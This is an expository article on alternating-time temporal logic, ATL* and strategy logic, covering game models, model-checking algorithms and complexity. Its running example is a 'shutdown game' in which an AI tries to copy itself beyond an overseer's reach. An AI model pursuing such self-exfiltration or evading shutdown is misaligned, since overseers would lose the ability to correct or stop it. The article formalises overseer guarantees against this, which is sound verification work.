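# Alternating-time temporal logic and strategy logic for specifying what an AI agent can enforce

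## What does it mean that an agent can enforce an outcome?

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what an agent or group of agents can bring about no matter what everyone else does. Computer scientists introduced it in 1997 for designing systems, such as communication protocols and railway-crossing controllers, that have to work in environments their designers don't control. The related language ATL* allows more complicated conditions on time, and the later strategy logic (SL) adds variables that stand for strategies. A program called a model checker checks whether a formula in one of these languages holds in a finite model of a system.

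These logics are relevant to AI agents, meaning AI systems that take many actions in a row with little human direction, because some requirements for such agents are claims about ability. An operator may want the agent to be unable to leave the computer it runs on, or may want to remain able to shut it down. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, bases trust in a containment mechanism on the contained system's inability to get around it. Checking such a requirement takes an exact definition of "able", which the logics draw from game theory.

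### The model

The definition uses a model called the concurrent game structure, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman defined in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002). It has a fixed number of players and a finite set of states, each labeled with the basic facts that are true there. A player can be a person, a program, or the whole environment of a program. At each state every player has at least one move. All players choose at the same time, and a transition function gives the next state for every combination of moves. Play continues this way without end.

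The shutdown game is a small example in which an AI works under an overseer. In the state "supervised", the AI picks work or copy (it tries to copy itself out of the overseer's reach), while the overseer picks watch, away or stop. The other two states are "free", where the copy has escaped, and "off", which is final.

| State | AI's move | Overseer's move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| supervised | work | watch | supervised |
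| supervised | work | away | supervised |
| supervised | work | stop | off |
| supervised | copy | watch | off |
| supervised | copy | away | free |
| supervised | copy | stop | off |
| free | stay | wait | free |
| free | return | wait | supervised |
| off | wait | wait | off |

Alur and colleagues count one transition for each combination of moves, so the size of a game is the product of the players' numbers of moves in each state, added up over all states. Here that is 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 9. A drawing of the game would have only six arrows, because several combinations lead to the same next state.

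The table also depends on assumptions about how the game works. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies three that concurrent game models normally make: every group of players always has some joint move, separate groups choose independently of each other, and each combination of moves by all the players has exactly one result. Independence fails when two people reach for the last free chair, since either can take it but they cannot both. The single-result assumption matters most in the shutdown game. It means that an overseer who watches always catches the copying, and that copying always succeeds when the overseer looks away. Neither is guaranteed in practice, so conclusions about the game may not hold for real monitoring.

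### Strategies and runs

A strategy is a complete plan for one player, formally a function that maps each finite history of states to a move available in the last state. "Always watch" is a strategy for the overseer. So is "watch for the first three steps and look away from then on", which depends on how long the game has lasted as well as on the present state. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, calls a strategy memoryless if it depends only on the present state, as the first does. In the shutdown game, the overseer has three memoryless strategies and the AI has four, since the AI chooses between two moves at supervised and two at free.

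A coalition is any set of players who choose their strategies together. It may have one member, or contain everybody, or be empty.

Even after a coalition has fixed its strategies, the game can usually unfold in more than one way, because the other players' choices are still open. Each way it can unfold is a run, an infinite sequence of states. The coalition's strategies allow a run if every step results from some combination of moves in which the members follow their strategies and the others do anything. Suppose the overseer always watches. Then the game either stays at supervised forever, or stays there until the AI tries to copy and then goes to off, so no allowed run contains free. Suppose instead that the AI always copies at supervised and always stays at free. This strategy allows exactly two runs from supervised. One goes to off and stays there, and the other goes to free and stays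 there.

A coalition can enforce an outcome if it has strategies such that every run they allow has that outcome. The coalition fixes its strategies first, and the same strategies must then succeed against every response by the other players. Alur and colleagues describe this as a game between a protagonist, who chooses the coalition's moves in each round, and an antagonist, who then chooses everyone else's moves. The other players need not be hostile; the antagonist is included so that the worst case is counted. Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, call this notion very weak by the standards of game theory, because it amounts to worst-case analysis with only winning and losing. It takes no account of the players' preferences, and a plan that succeeds 999 times in 1,000 does not enforce the outcome. This strictness is often useful for safety requirements,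 but less so for assessing how dangerous an AI is, since a plan that usually works can still do a lot of harm.

### Outcomes over time

An outcome is a property of a whole run. Four temporal operators describe such properties: X (at the next step), F (at some step), G (at every step) and U (until). One example of a run is supervised, supervised, free, supervised, off, off and so on. It arises if the AI works, copies while the overseer looks away, and then returns before the overseer stops it.

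| Formula | Meaning | On this run |
|---|---|---|
| X free | free at the next step | false |
| F free | free now or at some later step | true |
| G not-off | off at no step, now or later | false |
| supervised U free | free at some step, and supervised at every step before it | true |

At supervised, the overseer can enforce that the game is never at free (G not-free) by always watching, and can enforce that it reaches off by picking stop. The AI can enforce neither that the game reaches free nor that it avoids off. Whatever plan the AI follows, an overseer who always watches keeps the game out of free, and an overseer who picks stop ends it at once.

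The AI can enforce never-free on its own by always working. By copying, it can also make sure that the game leaves supervised at the next step, although the overseer's move decides whether it goes to off or to free. The overseer can enforce never-off by always looking away, and never-free by always watching, but no strategy of the overseer enforces both. Stop leads to off, and if the AI copies, watch leads to off and away leads to free. Being able to enforce each of two outcomes therefore doesn't mean being able to enforce both together. Wang explains that this is true in general because the action that secures one result need not be the action that secures the other.

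### One step at a time: Coalition Logic

The simplest logic of this kind, Coalition Logic, covers only what a coalition can guarantee at the next step. Its formula [C]φ means that coalition C has a joint move such that, for every joint move of the remaining players, φ is true at the next state. Pauly's *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (1999) uses a notion from the theory of voting and social choice, in which a coalition is effective for a set of states if it can guarantee that the next state lies in the set. He developed the logic further in his thesis, *Logic for Social Software* (2001), and the usual reference for it is his *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002).

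At supervised in the shutdown game, the overseer is effective in one step for {off} by picking stop, for {supervised, off} by watching, and for {supervised, free} by looking away. The AI is effective for {supervised, off} by working and for {off, free} by copying. Together they are effective for each single state. The empty coalition, which has no choices to make, is effective only for the set of all three states. Any coalition effective for a set is also effective for every set containing it, so this list determines all one-step power at supervised.

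The entry {off, free} means that the AI can guarantee "off or free" but can't guarantee either one alone. Pauly uses a formula of this shape to show that the number of players matters. The formula can be true when there is another player, but never when the agent is the only player, because a lone player who can guarantee "one or the other" can pick one of them. Pauly's thesis applies the logic mostly to voting procedures, including the German parliament's choice between Bonn and Berlin, and adds an operator for what a coalition can bring about at some time in the future.

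ATL already took that longer view, and Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman had published a preliminary version of it in 1997. Jamroga treats ATL and Pauly's logic as independent inventions and traces the wish for such a logic back to 1969, when John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted a program that could infer that a certain strategy would achieve a certain goal. In ATL, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means "coalition A can enforce φ", and Pauly's [A]φ becomes ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ.

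### Why "some run reaches it" is a different claim

Alur and colleagues started from a shortcoming of the temporal logics that engineers already used to verify hardware and software. Branching-time logic, whose standard form is computation tree logic (CTL), can express that some run from a state has a property (E) or that every run has it (A). These two quantifiers suit a closed system, whose behaviour depends only on its own state. For an open system, which interacts with an environment, we also want to know whether the system can make its own choices so that the property holds whatever the environment does.

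In the supervised state, "some run reaches free" is true, since the AI may copy while the overseer looks away, but neither the AI nor the overseer can enforce free alone, only together. "Every run reaches off" is false, because the AI may work forever while the overseer watches, but the overseer can still enforce off. CTL can express only the two extremes, which are what all players can enforce together ("some run") and what the empty coalition can enforce ("every run").

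CTL cannot express, in general, what an agent can enforce. Suppose we keep the game's six arrows but change who controls them, so that at supervised the AI alone chooses whether the next state is supervised, off or free, and the overseer can only wait. The truth of a CTL formula depends only on the arrows and labels, so every CTL formula has the same truth value in both games. But in the changed game the AI can enforce free, and the overseer can no longer enforce off. Alur and colleagues give another example, in which a process sets a variable x and its environment sets a variable y. In one version, the environment chooses y independently of the process's current choice. In the other, it can make y depend on the new value of x within the same step. Both versions have the same runs, but the environment has a strategy that keeps x and y equal at all times only in the second.

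Engineers who verified the memory protocol of the Gigamax, a multiprocessor computer, wanted to be sure that no processor could be blocked forever from a memory cell. They wrote a CTL formula requiring that there is always some run in which the processor reads and writes the cell. Alur and colleagues point out that this formula is true even if the processor gets access only when the others cooperate, which they call "collaborative possibility". The ATL version requires that the processor can get access whatever the others do, which is "adversarial possibility". Enforcement also matters when a designer combines components. A component that can enforce a goal can still do so inside a larger system, but if it only has some run that reaches the goal, the larger system may have no such run.

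### Why a rule about inputs and outputs expresses neither

A rule for an AI system often has a simpler form, which forbids a certain kind of output given a certain kind of input. In the shutdown game, such a rule might be "at supervised, do not pick copy". Jamroga notes that the classical account in AI describes an agent by a function from sequences of percepts to actions, and that game theorists call such a function a strategy. An input-output rule is a condition on this function alone, so whether a strategy complies does not depend on the overseer's replies or the states that the moves lead to.

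An AI's compliance with the rule does not show whether it can enforce free, or whether any run reaches free at all. Suppose an AI that always works is placed in three games. The first is the shutdown game as the table defines it, where some run reaches free but the AI cannot enforce free. In the second, the overseer has fallen asleep and its only move at supervised is away, so the AI can enforce free with a single move. In the third, a firewall defeats every attempt to copy, so copying while the overseer is away leaves the game at supervised, and no run reaches free. The AI complies with the rule and produces identical outputs in all three games.

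Wang distinguishes being unable to ensure an outcome from failing to ensure it, because a coalition may be able to ensure something and still not choose the action that would bring it about. A person facing a locked door is unable to enter, but a person who has promised to stay outside can still walk in.

One clear advantage of the input-output rule is that a tester can check it, input by input, by running the system, without modeling the overseer, the firewall or anything else around it. A claim about what the AI can enforce, by contrast, is true or false only relative to the full table of moves and next states, which someone has to write down correctly.

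## How does ATL state and check an ability?

ATL formulas consist of basic facts about states (such as free and off), the connectives "not" and "or", and claims about what a coalition can enforce. Alur and colleagues give this grammar, where p stands for any basic fact and A for any coalition:

```
φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U φ)
```

The bars separate the permitted forms, and φ can be any formula. "And" (∧) and "if ... then" are abbreviations that use ¬ and ∨, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ is short for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(true U φ). ATL requires a coalition directly in front of every temporal operator. So ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off is an ATL formula, but ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩(G not-free ∧ F off) is allowed only in ATL*, because one coalition governs two temporal operators. Checking ATL* formulas takes much more computation.

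A formula is true or false at a state. A basic fact is true wherever the model's labels include it, and ¬ and ∨ have their usual meaning. For abilities, the rule is:

> ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at state q if there are strategies, one for each member of A, such that ψ is true of every run from q that these strategies allow.

Here ψ is one temporal operator applied to its formulas. The rule permits strategies that use the whole history, but Alur and colleagues note that in ATL a coalition that can enforce ψ can do so with memoryless strategies.

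CTL's "every run" and "some run" are the two extreme cases of this rule. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ is true exactly when ψ is true of every run. ⟨⟨AI, overseer⟩⟩ψ is true exactly when ψ is true of some run, because the strategies of all the players together determine a single run.

### What "cannot" means

The formula ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that coalition A has no strategy that secures ψ. The other players may still be unable to secure the opposite. Suppose two people each show heads or tails at the same moment, and p is true if the coins match. Neither person can enforce p at the next step, and neither can enforce not-p. Alur and colleagues therefore add a second abbreviation, ⟦A⟧ψ, for "A cannot avoid ψ", which is defined as ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩¬ψ. In the coin game, the second player can't avoid p, although the first can't enforce it.

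Turn-based games, where only one player has a choice at each state, don't have this gap. The shutdown game has simultaneous moves, but it happens to have no gap at a single step either. For every set of next states, either the AI can force the game into the set or the overseer can keep it out.

Standard ATL also cannot express some guarantees. For example, an overseer might want to guarantee that the AI is not free unless a review board approves, without promising that approval ever comes. ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G not-free is too strong because it forbids freedom even after approval, and ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩(not-free U approved) is too strong because it requires the board to approve eventually. In CTL, one can write such a condition as "always or until". That doesn't work in ATL because the board decides which of the two happens, so the overseer may be able to guarantee that one or the other holds without being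 able to guarantee either alone. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008) proves that no formula of standard ATL can replace the operator needed here, which logicians call "release". Adding it does not make checking harder.

### The one-step operator

A model checker has to decide whether a suitable strategy exists without trying every strategy. The method of Alur and colleagues is based on one operation, Pre(A, Z), which finds the states where coalition A has a joint move that leads to a state in the set Z whatever the other players do.

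```
Pre(A, Z):
    Result := empty set
    for each state q:
        for each joint move a of A at q:
            if every reply of the other players to a leads from q into Z:
                add q to Result
    return Result
```

In the shutdown game, Pre(overseer, {off}) is {supervised, off}. It contains supervised because stop leads to off whether the AI works or copies, and it contains off because the game never leaves off. It does not contain free, because the overseer can only wait there and the AI may stay.

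Two loops turn this operation into a check for F and G:

```
can_reach(A, Target):        # where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F Target is true
    Z := Target
    repeat
        Old := Z
        Z := Old ∪ Pre(A, Old)
    until Z = Old
    return Z

can_keep(A, Safe):           # where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G Safe is true
    Z := Safe
    repeat
        Old := Z
        Z := Old ∩ Pre(A, Old)
    until Z = Old
    return Z
```

In can_reach, the set starts with the states where the target is already true and grows. After k rounds, it contains every state from which A can force the target within k steps. In can_keep, the set shrinks, and after k rounds it contains the states from which A can stay safe for at least k steps. Since the model has finitely many states, both loops eventually reach a fixed point, a set that another round leaves unchanged. For "φ₁ until φ₂", the growing loop starts from the φ₂ states and adds only those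 states of Pre(A, Old) where φ₁ is true.

These are the sets for four formulas in the shutdown game:

| Formula | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off | {off} | {supervised, off} | {supervised, off} |
| ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G not-free | {supervised, off} | {supervised, off} | |
| ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F free | {free} | {free} | |
| ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G not-off | {supervised, free} | {free} | {free} |

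The check of ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F free stops at {free} because neither of the AI's moves at supervised guarantees that the game goes to free. If the AI works, the game can't go to free, and if it copies while the overseer is watching, the game goes to off. The algorithm never misses a strategy for the same reason. At every state outside the final set, the other agents can answer each joint move of the coalition with a reply that keeps the game outside the set, so whatever strategy the coalition fixes, some run from such a state never reaches the target.

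The set in the last row shrinks because the AI can't avoid the off state from the supervised state, where the overseer may pick stop. The AI can avoid it from the free state by choosing stay.

The loops also produce the strategies. For G, the strategy picks, at each state in the final set, a move that keeps the game inside the set. At supervised that move is watch, so "always watch" enforces never-free. For F, the strategy must use the move that put the state into the set when it first entered. In the check for ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off, supervised entered the set in round 1 through the move stop, which does enforce off. In round 2, watching also leads from supervised into {supervised, off}, but an overseer who watches forever may never reach off. Choosing a move for each state in this way only works when the players can tell the states apart.

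### Formulas inside formulas

Each check returns a set of states, so the checker can handle a nested formula from the inside out. It computes the set for the innermost part, then treats membership in that set as a new basic fact.

The requirement that the overseer never loses the ability to shut the AI down, whatever anybody does, is written in ATL as ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off. The inner formula, ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off, is true at {supervised, off}. The shrinking loop for the empty coalition then keeps only states from which every combination of moves stays inside that set. The state supervised drops out because copy and away together lead to free. Only {off} remains, so the requirement is false at supervised. A weaker requirement, ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off, is true there because the overseer can preserve the ability by always watching. Unlike the first formula, it doesn't guarantee that the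 ability survives a careless overseer.

Alur and colleagues use the same pattern for a train that asks a controller for permission to enter a railway crossing. Whenever the train is outside without permission, the controller must be able to keep it out, which is written ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((outside ∧ ¬permission) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G outside). The controller must also not be able to force the train in whenever it is outside.

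In this example the train has no strategy that guarantees it ever enters the crossing, because "whatever the others do" includes a controller who refuses every request. If we think real controllers don't behave that way, we can add a fairness constraint, which excludes some infinite patterns of behavior. Under a strong constraint, a controller who receives infinitely many requests must grant infinitely many, so the train can enforce entry by asking repeatedly. A weak constraint applies only if a request stays pending forever. The controller can satisfy it by turning down each request, so the train has to ask again and still can't enforce entry. A modeler who assumes that a human overseer "eventually responds" has to choose between such readings, and the choice can change the result. Checking ATL still takes polynomial time with weak constraints, but it is PSPACE-complete with strong ones,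 meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

### The linear-time result

Alur and colleagues proved that the time needed to check a plain ATL formula is at most proportional to m × ℓ, where m is the number of transitions in the game and ℓ is the length of the formula. The shutdown game has 9 transitions and ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩F off has three symbols (the coalition, F and off), so m × ℓ is 27.

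The loops above are slower than this if run exactly as written, because each round goes through the whole table and there may be as many rounds as states. Alur and colleagues remove the extra factor by converting the game into one in which two sides take turns. At each state the coalition picks a joint move, which leads to an additional state that stands for that choice, and the remaining players then pick their reply. The converted game is only a constant factor larger than the table, and an older algorithm solves such games in linear time.

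CTL has the same m × ℓ bound, so checking ATL seems to take almost no more computation than checking CTL, though the comparison depends on what m counts.

### What the size hides

In *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, Bulling, Dix and Jamroga use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. One can test whether n is prime with about √n divisions. This is fast relative to n, but n is usually written with only about log n digits, and the method takes exponential time relative to the number of digits.

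In a game, m counts joint moves. If k agents each have d moves at each of n states, there are n × dᵏ transitions. With 10 agents and 4 moves each, each state has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint moves, so a model with 1,000 states has more than a billion transitions. An eleventh agent would quadruple both numbers. An ordinary CTL graph with 1,000 states has at most a million transitions, regardless of the number of agents.

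Nobody would write out a table with a million rows per state if a few conditions describe it. At supervised, the shutdown game comes down to a list that one reads from the top until a condition applies:

1. If the overseer stops, go to off.
2. If the AI copies and the overseer watches, go to off.
3. If the AI copies, go to free.
4. Otherwise, go to supervised.

The saving is small here but much larger with more agents. If ten overseers each have four moves, one of which stops the system, the condition "somebody stops" replaces 989,527 of the 1,048,576 rows.

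Laroussinie and colleagues determined how hard checking is when the model has this shorter form and the number of agents is not fixed in advance. Even computing Pre is hard, because it requires deciding whether the coalition has a joint move such that, for every reply, the first applicable condition leads into Z. This is as hard as deciding, for a Boolean formula with two groups of variables, whether the first group can be set so that the formula is true however the second is set. To see why, suppose each agent chooses the value of one variable, the coalition controls the first group, and the game goes to a state "yes" if the formula comes out true. The coalition can then enforce "yes" in one step exactly when the first group can be set in this way.

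Complexity theorists call this class of problems Σ₂ᵖ. It contains NP, the class in which a computer can quickly verify a correct guess, but in Σ₂ᵖ the guess must also work against every possible reply. Checking a whole ATL formula takes a polynomial number of such Pre computations, so the problem is in the class Δ₃ᵖ. Laroussinie and colleagues prove that it is among the hardest problems in that class, so no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

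This corrected an earlier result of Jamroga and Dix, who had placed the whole problem in Σ₂ᵖ. Their algorithm treated "A cannot enforce φ" as meaning that the other agents can enforce not-φ, which is false in games like the one with the two coins. The other agents may be able to counter each of A's moves only once they know it. The earlier result still holds for formulas that never negate an ability.

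### When the model is a program

Even the short list of conditions includes every state, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables or parts in the system. A system with r yes-or-no variables can have 2ʳ states, which is over a billion for 30 variables. If 20 copies of the three-state shutdown game run side by side, each with its own AI and overseer, the combined system has 3²⁰ states, or about 3.5 billion, because the parts' states can occur in any combination. This growth is called the state explosion problem.

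Users of model checkers therefore write models as programs. Van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge (2006), in *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking*, studied a simplified version of the input language of the ATL checker MOCHA. In this language each agent is a module that controls some yes-or-no variables and has a list of rules of the form "if this condition is true, the agent may make these changes". The paper shows that checking ATL on such programs is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm needs exponential time on some inputs. Unlike the statement about Δ₃ᵖ, this result doesn't depend on the unproven assumption that P and NP differ.

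| How someone writes the model | What its size counts | Cost of checking ATL |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | every joint move at every state | linear in size × formula length |
| States with lists of conditions | states, agents and conditions | Δ₃ᵖ-complete |
| Program | the program's text | EXPTIME-complete |

For this reason van der Hoek and colleagues call the linear-time result "perhaps misleading". CTL also gets harder to check on programs, but it is only PSPACE-complete, so as far as is known it is easier to check than ATL. Even Coalition Logic is PSPACE-complete on their programs, because a formula can nest one-step claims many levels deep. For both Coalition Logic and ATL, checking a formula in a given program is then as hard as testing its satisfiability, meaning whether any model makes it true. People had often preferred model checking to theorem proving because it seemed to need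 much less computation, but for programs that advantage disappears in the worst case.

These are worst cases, and a checker doesn't always have to visit the states one by one. The algorithm of Alur and colleagues works on sets of states, and a short Boolean expression can stand for a very large set. For example, "copy 7 is not free" is true in two thirds of the 3.5 billion states in the system with 20 copies. CTL tools already stored such expressions as compact diagrams, and MOCHA does the same for ATL. The hard step is again computing Pre. For CTL the checker must decide whether some next state lies in the set, which is an NP problem on a model with Boolean variables. For ATL it must decide whether some move leads into the set whatever the reply, and Alur and colleagues note that this can require polynomial space or even nondeterministic exponential time with as few as two players.

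## What do ATL* and strategy logic add, and at what cost?

ATL requires a coalition in front of every temporal operator, which excludes many goals that put several conditions on the same run. Suppose a controller handles requests, like the one at the railway crossing. We can't require it to grant infinitely many requests, because the train may stop asking. What we want is that if requests keep coming, the controller keeps granting them. In ATL* this is:

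```
⟨⟨controller⟩⟩(G F request → G F grant)
```

G F means "infinitely often", because at every step the event happens then or later. The formula is true if the controller has a strategy that ensures every run contains either finitely many requests or infinitely many grants. Alur and colleagues note that ATL cannot express this property.

Adding a coalition before the inner operator of ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩GF grant gives a legal ATL formula, ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G⟨⟨controller⟩⟩F grant, but changes the meaning. A controller with a single permit can make the ATL formula true by never giving the permit out, because it can then still grant a request at every step, but it cannot grant infinitely many requests.

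ATL* can also express fairness constraints, which a modeler otherwise has to add to the game. For example, ⟨⟨train⟩⟩((G F request → G F grant) → F inside) means that a train can enter the crossing if the controller is fair. The assumption about the controller is visible in the formula.

A strategy may need memory to achieve a combined goal. In the shutdown game, the AI and the overseer can together make the game visit both free and off, written in ATL* as ⟨⟨AI, overseer⟩⟩(F free ∧ F off). At supervised, the AI copies while the overseer looks away. The AI then returns to supervised, and the overseer stops it. They need a different joint move on the second visit to supervised, so no memoryless strategy works. Laroussinie, in a survey of temporal logics for games, uses a goal of the same form to show that ATL*, unlike ATL, needs strategies with memory.

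### Checking ATL* as a game against an automaton

The loops that check ATL only record which states belong to a set, which isn't enough when the right move depends on the past. A checker can handle this by adding the relevant part of the past to the state. To check ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, it first turns the goal ψ into an automaton, a finite machine that reads a run state by state and accepts it exactly if ψ is true of it. The checker then builds a larger game, whose positions each pair a game state with an automaton state, and decides whether A can make the automaton accept no matter what the other players do.

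For F free ∧ F off, the automaton needs four states, one for each combination of "free seen or not" and "off seen or not". The larger game has at most 3 × 4 = 12 positions, and a memoryless strategy is enough there because the automaton's state supplies the memory that the players need. At supervised, the players copy and look away if nothing has been seen, and the overseer stops if free has been seen.

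The automaton has to be deterministic, meaning that the part of the run it has read so far determines its state. A nondeterministic automaton may guess how the run will continue, and it accepts if some series of guesses turns out to be right. This works for a single given run, but in a game the other players choose the continuation after the guess and can make it wrong.

Converting a formula to a deterministic automaton can increase its size exponentially twice. A nondeterministic automaton for a formula of length ℓ can need around 2^ℓ states, because its states record which parts of the formula must still come true. A deterministic automaton must track the set of states the nondeterministic one could be in, and the number of such sets is exponential in the number of those states.

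For example, suppose users enter codes of n bits and the goal is that the last code matches some earlier one. A formula of length roughly n² can express this goal. But a deterministic automaton has to store the set of codes entered so far, since the last code could match any of them. There are 2ⁿ codes, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) sets of codes. For n = 5 that is 32 codes and about 4.3 billion sets, and for n = 6 it is 64 codes and about 18 billion billion sets.

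Alur and colleagues check this with tree automata. Each strategy of the coalition determines a tree of the runs it allows. One automaton accepts the trees in which every branch satisfies ψ, and another accepts the trees that the coalition's strategies can produce. The coalition can enforce ψ exactly if some tree is accepted by both. For a game of size m and a formula of length ℓ, this takes time m^(2^O(ℓ)). For a fixed formula, the time is polynomial in m, but its exponent grows quickly with ℓ.

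They also prove that no method can do fundamentally better, because checking ATL* is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. Their proof starts from program synthesis, the problem of deciding whether some program can satisfy a given formula whatever inputs it receives. This problem is 2EXPTIME-hard even when the number of input and output signals is fixed, so the game in the proof has a fixed size and all the difficulty comes from the formula.

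Laroussinie reports that the complexity bound for checking ATL* stays the same if a short list of conditions replaces the full table of moves. The list makes checking ATL much harder, but for ATL* the difficulty due to the formula already outweighs this increase.

### One strategy for two demands

ATL* combines conditions on one run, but some requirements compare several runs. For example, we want the overseer to prevent every escape but still let a well-behaved AI keep working. An overseer who always picks stop prevents every escape but ends the work at the first step. We therefore need a single overseer strategy that keeps the game out of the state free whatever the AI does, and also leaves the AI some way to stay in the state supervised forever. A formula ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩ψ can't express this, because ψ must hold on every run the strategy allows, including runs in which the AI tries to copy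 and the overseer rightly shuts it down.

Strategy logic (SL) can express it because it has variables for strategies. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced the first version in 2007 for two players who take turns. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, generalized it to any number of agents who move at the same time. Their version adds three constructs to the temporal operators:

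- ∃x φ means that there is a strategy x for which φ is true.
- ∀x φ means that φ is true for every strategy x.
- (a, x)φ means that φ is true when agent a follows strategy x.

Once every agent has a strategy, only one run is possible, and the temporal operators describe that run. In strategy logic, the ATL formula ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G not-free becomes ∃x ∀y (overseer, x)(AI, y) G not-free.

The order of the quantifiers can change whether a formula is true. In the two-coin game, the first player has a matching plan for each plan of the second, so ∀y ∃x holds, but ∃x ∀y fails because no single plan matches them all.

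In SL, strategies aren't tied to particular agents, so a formula can bind two agents to the same strategy, which would suit modelling two copies of one program. Chatterjee and colleagues' version of the logic did not allow this.

The requirement on the overseer is now:

```
∃x ( ∀y (overseer, x)(AI, y) G not-free
     ∧ ∃z (overseer, x)(AI, z) G supervised )
```

The overseer's strategy x is the same in both lines, while the AI's strategy can differ. Each strategy in the following table is a candidate for x:

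| Overseer's strategy | No AI strategy reaches free | Some AI strategy stays at supervised forever |
|---|---|---|
| always watch | yes | yes, by always working |
| always stop | yes | no |
| always look away | no | yes, by always working |
| watch three times, then look away | no | yes, by always working |

The formula is true at supervised because "always watch" meets both demands. No other behavior at supervised does, because if the overseer looks away at any step, the AI may copy at that step, and if the overseer stops at any step, no run stays at supervised forever.

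### Why ATL cannot tie the demands together

The nearest ATL formula is ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G not-free ∧ ⟨⟨AI, overseer⟩⟩G supervised. It is weaker because the overseer may use one strategy to prevent escapes and a different one to keep the AI running.

We can see the difference by removing the move watch from the game, so that the overseer can only look away or stop. The ATL formula is still true, because the overseer can prevent escapes by stopping, and the two agents can stay at supervised if the AI works and the overseer looks away. The SL formula is now false, because stopping ends the AI's work and looking away lets the AI escape.

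In fact, removing watch doesn't change the truth value of any ATL formula. The checking algorithm uses the moves only to compute the one-step operation Pre, which stays the same for every coalition:

- **The overseer:** Watching guarantees "supervised or off", but stopping guarantees off and therefore also "supervised or off".
- **The AI:** Working still leads to supervised or off, and copying still leads to free or off.
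- **Both together:** They can still choose any of the three states.
- **The empty coalition:** The same three next states are still possible.

This also holds for ATL*, because every ATL* formula has an equivalent that uses only ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X and fixed points, as Alur and colleagues show. So neither logic can express the SL formula above.

A modeler who wants to stay within ATL can change the model instead. The table could have two versions of off, one for an AI that tried to copy and one for an AI that was working when the overseer stopped it. The requirement would then be ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩G(not-free ∧ not-stopped-while-working), which is an ATL formula and takes linear time to check. This works here because you can tell from any single run whether the AI behaved well. But the person who writes the table has to know in advance which facts about the past will matter.

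### Nash equilibrium as a formula

Game theorists' standard solution concept also compares runs. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent that misses its goal could reach it by changing only its own strategy. Let the overseer's goal be G not-free and the AI's goal G not-off. Applied to the shutdown game, the formula of Mogavero and colleagues is:

```
∃x ∃y (overseer, x)(AI, y)
  ( (∃z (AI, z) G not-off → G not-off)
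    ∧ (∃z (overseer, z) G not-free → G not-free) )
```

The inner (AI, z) replaces the AI's strategy y with z and leaves the overseer's strategy x in place. If some z would keep the AI running against x, then y must do so too. The second line applies the same condition to the overseer.

The formula is true at supervised, and more than one pair of strategies makes it true. If the overseer always watches and the AI always works, both reach their goals. If the overseer always stops, the AI misses its goal whatever strategy it uses, so this is an equilibrium too. The formula means only that an equilibrium exists, not that the agents will end up in one.

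Mogavero and colleagues also give a formula for what they call stable sets of strategies, in which no agent can spoil another's success without changing its own result. Watching and working is not stable, because the overseer could switch to stopping, which would still prevent escapes but make the AI miss its goal. The equilibrium in which the overseer always stops is stable. They find a similar pattern in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual silence is an equilibrium but only mutual betrayal is a stable one.

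These formulas cover only deterministic strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, repeated until somebody wins, the equilibrium formula is false, because for any two fixed plans at least one player could have won by switching plans. Game theorists solve this by letting players choose at random, which SL does not allow.

### Does an inner claim keep the outer strategy?

In ATL and ATL*, a nested ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ drops every strategy chosen outside it. For example, ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩(G not-free ∧ ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G supervised) looks like the worked SL formula, but its inner part means that the AI can stay at supervised against every possible overseer, including one who stops the AI. The inner part is false, which makes the whole formula false, even though an overseer who always watches would leave the AI running.

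Laroussinie describes the same problem with a server that should handle the requests of n clients. We want one strategy for the server under which every client can get its requests granted. Three attempts in ATL* fail:

- If the inner claim is ⟨⟨client⟩⟩F grant, each client has to be able to force the grant against any behavior of the server.
- If it is ⟨⟨server, client⟩⟩F grant, the server may use a different strategy for each client.
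- If a single coalition contains the server and all the clients, the formula assumes that the clients cooperate with each other.

A new operator, ⟨·B·⟩, solves this by keeping the strategies that outer operators have fixed, which are called the strategy context. For the server, the inner claim becomes ⟨·client·⟩F grant. For the shutdown game, ⟨⟨overseer⟩⟩(G not-free ∧ ⟨·AI·⟩G supervised) is equivalent to the worked SL formula, because the AI only has to succeed against the overseer's chosen strategy.

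An agent in a strategy context can still switch strategies, because an inner operator that names it again gives it a new one. In 2007, Thomas Ågotnes, Valentin Goranko and Wojciech Jamroga proposed a stricter variant in which strategies are irrevocable. Once an agent has chosen a strategy, the game is restricted to the moves that the strategy allows, and the inner formulas are evaluated in this smaller game.

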